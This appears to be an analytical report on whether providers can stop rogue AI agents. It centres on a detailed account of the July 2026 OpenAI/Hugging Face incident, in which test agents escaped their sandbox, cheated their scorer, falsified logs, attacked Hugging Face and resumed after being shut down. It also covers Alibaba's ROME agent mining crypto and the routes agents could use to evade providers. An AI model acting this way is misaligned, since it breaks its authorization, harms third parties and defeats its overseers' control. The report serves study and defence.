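These figures describe the market for very large jobs. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the capacity of the smallest data center in that estimate. Many much smaller companies could rent one out, and the November 2026 rule gives them no reason to check who a customer with one server is. (A later section covers sellers that take crypto and ask for no identification.)

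Heim and Egan warned that stricter rules for US companies could also drive customers to countries with fewer rules, and lead US companies to transfer their foreign data centers to owners outside US jurisdiction. They saw the supply of chips as one way to make other countries cooperate. The November rule uses the chip supply this way. Besides the license for data centers with Chinese customers, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers.

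McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. The threat of losing future chips may well make such companies more careful about large Chinese customers. It is less useful against small agents, which don't need the newest chips and can use those already installed.

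The big companies' market share is also a poor guide to how much protection they could provide. In the earlier worked example, a population of agents eventually grew even though 95% of hosts acted against it.

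## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This should have been an easy case for a chokepoint, because OpenAI had far more control over these agents than a provider has over a customer's agents. It had made the models, ran the machines, kept the logs, and could end any run without asking anyone.

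Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that is often precise to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

### What the agents were trying to do

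The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared a server from which they could install software, and they discovered that they could use it as a message board. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

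Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each code, so they searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

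### How the incident unfolded

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents get internet access that OpenAI didn't intend; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents, but they let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the shared server; responders find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
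| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack fades |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
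| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face realize that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The starting date is a little uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff, in a conference talk, had traced the incident's origins to May 7. OpenAI's later report mentions a file that an agent left on the shared server on April 20 and a failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8. The first known message is dated May 12.

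OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents on July 8. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread joined in.

Most of the agents' 17,600 or so actions at Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune. But in less than 13 hours, the agents got from one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model to customers.

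### How long detection took

The detection lag depends on which event one counts from and which response one counts to.

| From | To the alert on July 19 |
|---|---|
| First message, May 12 | 68 days |
| First unintended internet access, May 26 | 54 days |
| Internet access regained, July 8 | 11 days |
| First commands run at Hugging Face, July 11 | 8 days |

Hugging Face took about two days to cut off the agents. It did so on July 13, according to a reconstruction by Philipp Dubach, although it could see neither the model nor its reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

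The 68-day figure understates how observant OpenAI was, because its staff noticed parts of the activity three times before July 19. A detection lag should end when someone able to stop the activity notices it. By that standard, the lag arguably ended after 46 days, on June 27, when the responders considered stopping the run and advised that this wasn't necessary. For the remaining 22 days, the main problem was that OpenAI staff didn't understand what they were seeing.

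OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. (Simon Willison, a software developer, dates this to July 16 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.) On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found while investigating its own alert. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had evidence the other needed, and they made the connection almost by accident.

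### Why OpenAI didn't stop the agents sooner

Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI already had monitors that read this text and flag dangerous behavior. It used them on much of its training and on most of its staff's coding agents. But it did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI says that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitors would probably do less well against an unfamiliar kind of incident. The security team might also have reacted to the alert as the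 responders did on June 27.

Their decision is easier to understand because the alerts were traced to a test in which the agents had been told to hack, whereas a security alert normally suggests an intruder. A provider whose customers include security companies also has difficulty telling attacks from authorized tests. The Chinese spies whom Anthropic banned in 2025 had exploited this difficulty by claiming to test defenses.

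The team that saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May also apparently didn't get this across to the people who handled the July 5 outage. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board, or at least of its significance, but its responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days before the outage. OpenAI treated the outage as a security problem with one server, fixed the flaws it knew about, and let the tests resume within two days.

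A provider's logs are useful only if the agents can't change them. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the transcript, so that a recorded command was not the one the agent had run. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These reports are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts.

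The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning. This made them easier to catch than agents trying to hide from their developer would be, so a monitor that performs well on these transcripts might perform much worse on transcripts from such agents.

### What stopping the agents achieved

The shutdown on July 5 stopped the agents only briefly. OpenAI took the shared server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new board. The research model had been trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in unauthorized ways, a tendency that deleting the messages did not change.

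The clearest evidence that cutting off the model works comes from an apparently unplanned event early on July 12, when many runs ended, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a central coordinator of the attack. They don't know why the runs ended. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, though the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer also contributed. Some agents continued and were still copying source code early on July 13.

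This is the expected result in case A. OpenAI's report describes no agents taking a copy of their own model, so ending a run ended that agent.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 and OpenAI began stopping runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents, by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI acted too late to help Hugging Face, but stopping the runs presumably limited the damage to OpenAI.

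Stopping an agent also leaves in place whatever it has produced. On the same day, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used them to regain administrator access. Agents on the message board also handed unfinished work to newcomers. One of the main organizers was a new agent that had received a file of research from the agent that started the board. A provider that ends a run therefore has to remove what the run left behind, or a later agent may resume the work.

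OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models. Six days later, it found one more version still running, though with little traffic. If OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy of its own model on its own machines, a cloud company would probably struggle to find all the copies of an agent among its customers.

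### What the other companies could see

Modal, a cloud company that rents out machines for running code, unknowingly provided compute for the attack. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password. Agents took over the customer's part of the system on July 9 and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They were still using it late on July 12, more than three days after taking it over.

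Modal stresses that its platform was never compromised and that no other customers were affected. Modal published its note after Hugging Face had named it in a technical timeline, and the note doesn't mention any alert or action by Modal during the attack. Modal may have noticed something and not said so. But the application existed to run strangers' code, so the agents' activity may not have looked unusual.

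An identity check at Modal would not have helped, because its customer was legitimate. The agents used four accounts on four outside services, all belonging to other people whose login details were exposed online. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The storage account later helped investigators, because OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files in that account.

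When Hugging Face, the victim, asked commercial models to analyze the attack, the API providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking agents were running without those safeguards. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It says it had not anticipated the refusals, and recommends that other companies have such a model ready before they are attacked.

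### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a clear need to stop it.

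On September 20, another research model got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. The new system's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Detection was much faster than in July, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

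OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It has since moved this work offline and had its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these models still found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. This gave OpenAI a chance to close those routes before resuming frontier training.

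OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's current safeguards. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). For other cases, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system breaks down, it is designed to stop the models' output.

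The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If an alert comes after 15 minutes, someone responds three minutes later, and the responders take their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent would run for about 49 minutes. A response that fast would have prevented most of the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But if nobody recognizes a problem for weeks, it hardly matters whether the final step takes 35 seconds or five hours.

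An API provider would find some of these rules hard to copy, because a false alarm does much more harm to a customer than to OpenAI's researchers. A service with a billion users would find it even harder to accept a system that halts all output when it fails.

OpenAI's customers get some protection that the test agents lacked. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and people who build their own agents with the API may not use the same instructions.

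### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The data was also missing some of the activity of the agents involved in the incident. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but they say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

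They also admit that they chose some wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

The investigation's narrow scope matters most here. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The evidence on how the agents behaved is therefore partly independent, but the explanation of why OpenAI took so long to stop them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

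OpenAI had some reason to present its failures favorably, but it published several embarrassing facts in its report, including the decision on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report to conclude that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

### A warning shot or a badly run test?

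OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. On this view, the incident matters because no person directed the agents and because they achieved together what they could not have alone. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to become equally capable soon.

Others put more of the blame on OpenAI. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The computer scientist Vishal Misra objects to the word "rogue" and blames the agents' training, a view that OpenAI's findings partly support. The research model had earned rewards for cheating and for probing the systems around it, and it did both more often as training went on. OpenAI then gave it impossible tasks and a lot of time. Adrien Carreira of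 Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated its most destructive commands.

But training doesn't fully explain what happened. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One paused because it thought the attack was wrong, then went ahead when another agent told it to. OpenAI's new rules may largely solve the problem if it was mainly careless testing, but they will do nothing about agents that run elsewhere if the main problem was a capability that others will soon have.

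### Alibaba's ROME agent

An earlier case at Alibaba shows that a cloud company's security system can detect a rogue agent. The agent was ROME, a model that Alibaba researchers trained to carry out long tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced the model, contains a short passage on unsafe behavior during training. The press reported on the passage in March 2026.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the alerts continued, they compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions. The agent had diverted processors to mining and, in one instance,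 opened a connection to an outside machine, though none of its tasks called for either.

The firewall detected this without access to the model's reasoning, which is encouraging for compute providers. But hackers often use stolen servers to mine cryptocurrency, so security systems are already designed to detect it. Traffic from an agent that only sent requests to a model and visited websites would have looked much less suspicious.

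Alibaba was both the cloud company and the developer, so its researchers could match the firewall's alerts to the agent's logs. An outside compute provider would have had only the alerts, and might well have told the customer that someone had hacked its servers.

The account comes only from Alibaba's researchers. It doesn't give the dates, the amount mined or how long the agent had been mining before the first alert, so the detection lag can't be compared with OpenAI's.

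## Moving to open-weight models

An agent that loses its account with a closed model's developer can switch to another model and keep the same program, memory and credentials. If the new model is open-weight, its developer never sees the agent's requests and has no account to close.

Developers can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this among the controls they permanently give up, along with monitoring, banning users and fixing weak safeguards. AISI also says that people who depend on an open-weight model benefit because no provider can change or retire it, and a rogue agent would benefit in the same way.

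How much control providers keep depends on where the new model runs. A company that hosts the model can still read the requests and close the account, and a compute provider can turn off the machines it rents out (case B). If the agent's side owns or has hijacked the hardware (case C), no seller can stop the agent by refusing service.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. Using this method, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag measures how long an ability stays exclusive to closed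 models, so it can be short even when the difference in ability is large.

Open-weight models have trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The average gap is 8 points on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

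AISI estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that the lag depends on whether the questions are public.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
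|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

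The private benchmarks may better predict how well a rogue agent would do. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but the agent would face many problems that nobody had prepared it for.

In October 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models briefly almost closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and two other leading closed models scored 53. Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come this close before. These scores reflect a single point in time, however, and both OpenAI and Google released new models in November.

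If these estimates are about right, an agent that providers shut out of the best closed models could get similar abilities elsewhere within four to ten months, and somewhat weaker ones immediately.

### Long tasks and prices

A rogue agent has to keep working for days without help, and open-weight models seem to be further behind at this than at short tasks. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, while on short hacking tasks it was only four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

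Open-weight models differ a lot from each other too. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)* reports that the two score similarly on automating office software (62% and 58%). On long programming tasks in a terminal, GLM-5.3 scores 42% and Kimi K3 scores 13%, even though Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large. Kimi K3 also takes about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 on office projects, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This would be less of a problem for an agent that nobody is waiting for than for a person who wants an answer.

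Open-weight models are often much cheaper. The average prices in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* match a mix of 70% repeated input (which hosts discount), 20% new input and 10% output. The table applies that mix to the very active agent described earlier, which uses 5 million tokens a day. The GPT-6 Astra figure uses list prices from Artificial Analysis (2026).

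| Model | Type | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $7.70 | $38.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $1.54 | $7.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | $0.90 | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | $0.18 | $0.90 |

The $200 that the blogging agent earned in a week would pay for 44 days of GLM-5.3. A ban from an expensive closed model could therefore help an agent reach the break-even point that Qu and colleagues describe, unless the agent earns less with the cheaper model.

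Open-weight models are not always cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. Some open-weight models also use more tokens to do the same job. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million output tokens on the company's tests, against a median of 87 million. AISI accounted for such differences by comparing the cost per task on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

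### How much hardware a model needs

To run a model at a reasonable speed, its weights should fit in the processors' memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model's weights are numbers called parameters, which engineers can compress to about 4 bits each, usually with some loss of quality. A model with one trillion parameters then needs 500 GB of memory. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB and fits on one good consumer graphics card.

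| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 processors of 80 GB (three servers) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 processors (one server) |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 processors (one server) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 processors |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 90 GB | 2 processors |
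| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |

These models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion of its 180 billion. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may require different parameters.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed for a single agent. If a tenth of its 5 million daily tokens are output, the agent has to generate about six tokens a second. Moonshot's own service generates 77 a second for each user, so an agent could run on hardware that is very slow by commercial standards.

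### Which agents still need a provider

An agent needs about 18 powerful processors to run the best open-weight model. Few individuals own that many, and a hijacked machine is unlikely to have them, so the agent will almost certainly depend on a host or a compute provider.

For one agent, buying tokens from a host is far cheaper than renting a server. At the prices from Palisade's copying experiment, a server with eight of the more powerful processors costs $480 to $768 a day. A host charges $4.50 for 5 million tokens of GLM-5.3. If very active copies each used that many tokens a day, about 110 to 170 of them would have to share a rented server before it became cheaper, assuming it could keep up with them all. The compute provider could then stop all of them by turning off that server.

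A lone agent on a budget would therefore probably choose the arrangement in which a company can still read its requests, but it would have many such companies to try. Artificial Analysis lists 18 offers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3, although some companies appear more than once. Suppose 18 hosts each have a 90% chance of recognizing and refusing a particular agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Even if each had a 99% chance of refusing, the agent would find a willing host 17% of the time. Hosts could do better than this by sharing information about banned customers.

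Some open-weight models have few hosts. Tencent's Hy4 scores second among the large open-weight models, but Artificial Analysis lists Tencent as its only host. Anyone can download the model, but an agent without its own hardware would depend on Tencent to run it, at least until other companies offered it.

An agent that can work with a small model may not need a provider. On Epoch AI's index, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen scores 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. The margins of error are several points either way. In August 2025, Epoch AI found more generally that models that can run on consumer hardware catch up with the best closed models within a year.

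Small models can already do some of what a rogue agent would need. Qwen3.6-27B sometimes managed to copy itself in Palisade's experiment, and its weights would take up less than 14 GB at 4 bits per weight. But a model this small would probably struggle more than a large one to earn money or deal with unexpected problems.

### Has anyone actually switched?

The best-documented switch to an open-weight model was by a victim, Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help it. No rogue agent is known to have lost access to a closed model and continued with an open-weight one.

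Malware built around an open-weight model also exists, at least as a prototype. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock relied on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so there was no API key for a provider to revoke. It had no known victims, and researchers at New York University soon said they had built it for a study.

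PromptLock shows that malware can work without a model API provider, but its model still has to run somewhere. The model has 20 billion parameters, which take up about 10 GB at 4 bits each. That is a lot for malware to bring along unnoticed, and many office computers would run the model very slowly. If the attackers keep the model on a separate server instead, defenders can look for that server.

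An agent might also find a model that someone else has left open to the public. In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that were running open-weight models and accepting requests from strangers. They counted these machines over 293 days, so fewer were online at any one time. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. An agent using one would not need an account or have to pay, and the owner might never look at the requests. The survey is not evidence that rogue agents were using these machines.

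In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting its flat-rate subscriptions cover OpenClaw, a free program for running agents with whichever model the user chooses. Users could pay Anthropic by the token, choose another company's closed model or switch to an open-weight one. Figures on how many did each would be better data on moves to open-weight models, but nobody seems to have published them.

No one knows how much use shifts to open-weight models after a ban or restriction, because inference, unlike payments between crypto mixers, leaves no public record. Even a sudden rise in their use would be hard to attribute to the ban or restriction, because open-weight models have been getting better and cheaper for everyone.

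### Compute without an identity check

Permissionless compute is machine time that anyone can buy, usually with crypto and without an identity check. It would let an agent with money but no identity documents run an open-weight model. Hu and Long (2026) conclude in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that an agent can already buy its own inference. Their examples are Venice.ai, which sells inference from open-weight models for crypto without requiring an account, and Phala, which offers sealed machines for confidential computing.

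Qu and colleagues also name OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that sell access to models and accept crypto. A company that accepts crypto may still ask customers to identify themselves, so these two may not be permissionless. No one seems to have counted the sellers that don't ask for identification, or estimated how many agents they could serve.

Hu and Long also write that no company has to consent to such a purchase. This seems too strong, since Venice.ai is a company that could refuse a customer or receive a court order. A network of many sellers would be harder to shut down, but each machine in it would still have an owner.

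The owner of a machine with sealed hardware can still switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), distinguishes confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (they can't tamper with the program) and availability (the program keeps running). Sealed hardware provides only the first two. Blockchains provide availability but are too expensive for running a large model. An agent on sealed machines would therefore still have to copy itself faster than their owners shut it down.

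Allen and colleagues also report that mainstream AI has made little use of decentralized infrastructure so far, and that supporters of this infrastructure haven't rigorously compared its costs with those of ordinary services. Allen and colleagues still list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, and say researchers still need to find out which of these threats are realistic.

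### Agents built to resist shutdown

The main live example is Spore.fun, which started in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes its agents as running on sealed hardware, with their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue crypto tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Some survived in the market and others died out. They also exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants began to behave differently from each other.

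Hu and co-authors call agents like these "sovereign" because the hardware can generate an agent's secret keys and hide them even from the person who launched it. Hu and Long write that no human can reach in and stop the Spore.fun agents. That may be true of the program inside the sealed hardware, but the agents still relied on several other parties:

- The social media company could suspend their accounts, which they presumably needed to attract buyers.
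- The owners of the machines could turn them off.
- Whoever supplied the model could stop supplying it, unless the agents had their own copy.
- Investors could stop buying the tokens.

Spore.fun is evidence that agents can hold money and reproduce with little human involvement. It is weak evidence about whether they can resist shutdown, because their survival depended on a market and there is no sign that hosts or platforms worked together to remove them.

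Hu's other agents are imaginary. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* presents a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, for agents whose owners have died. Such an agent would keep trading, because nothing on a blockchain shows whether an inactive owner has died. If it ran out of money, it would freeze, and anyone could revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a human heir.

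Hu and Fangting then used language models to play out attacks on their own standard. The attackers first forge proof of an owner's death to steal the owner's agents. The defenders respond with more witnesses, waiting periods and stricter checks that owners are human. Finally, an agent hires people to pass the checks for it and becomes its own heir. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never ends, because every stricter check makes a fake identity more valuable.

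This is a thought experiment, but identity checks at exchanges and cloud companies have the same weakness. However, a check that agents can sometimes get past still slows their spread. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around an agent, such as websites that delist it and stablecoin issuers that freeze its money.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* presents a working website where people design agents to act for them after death, but the site only simulates the agents. One participant wanted an agent to keep their social media photos looking good forever. The company that runs the social network could stop this by closing the account.

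### Duties on hosts and limits on release

Regulators could extend customer checks and incident reporting to companies that host open-weight models. Hosts are a sensible target because they can read an agent's requests, and because a single agent saves so much by using a host rather than running the model itself. US law would cover much of the market, since Databricks, Modal, DigitalOcean and Fireworks all host leading Chinese models. The main weakness is that an agent could move to a foreign host or to its own hardware. Small hosts would also find compliance expensive.

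Developers can also make models less dangerous before releasing them. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were available.

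AISI says users can often easily reverse training that makes a model refuse requests, so removing an ability should last longer. Refusals posed little obstacle in AISI's tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. But someone with enough data could retrain a model to restore a missing skill, and an agent that pays for its hosting honestly has little need to hack anyone. Removing an ability from one company's model also achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model that still has it.

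Governments have done little about open-weight releases so far. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A mandatory US review would not bind Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, unless China agreed to something similar.

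Limits on release would take away some benefits of open-weight models. AISI points out that organizations can adapt these models to their own work and run them without sending data to a model provider. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Companies that rely on an open-weight model also don't have to worry that its developer will suddenly withdraw it.

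Defenders benefit from open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week. Papadatos thinks developers should keep dangerous abilities out of open releases. Hugging Face's experience supports giving defenders a model that will help them, but closed providers could meet much of that need by relaxing safeguards for verified security teams.

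Stronger defenses would help no matter which model an agent uses. AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, so defenders with access to those closed models should have an advantage for a while.

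They would have to use that time well. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Browser makers could counter this by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, without knowing who or what is behind an attack.
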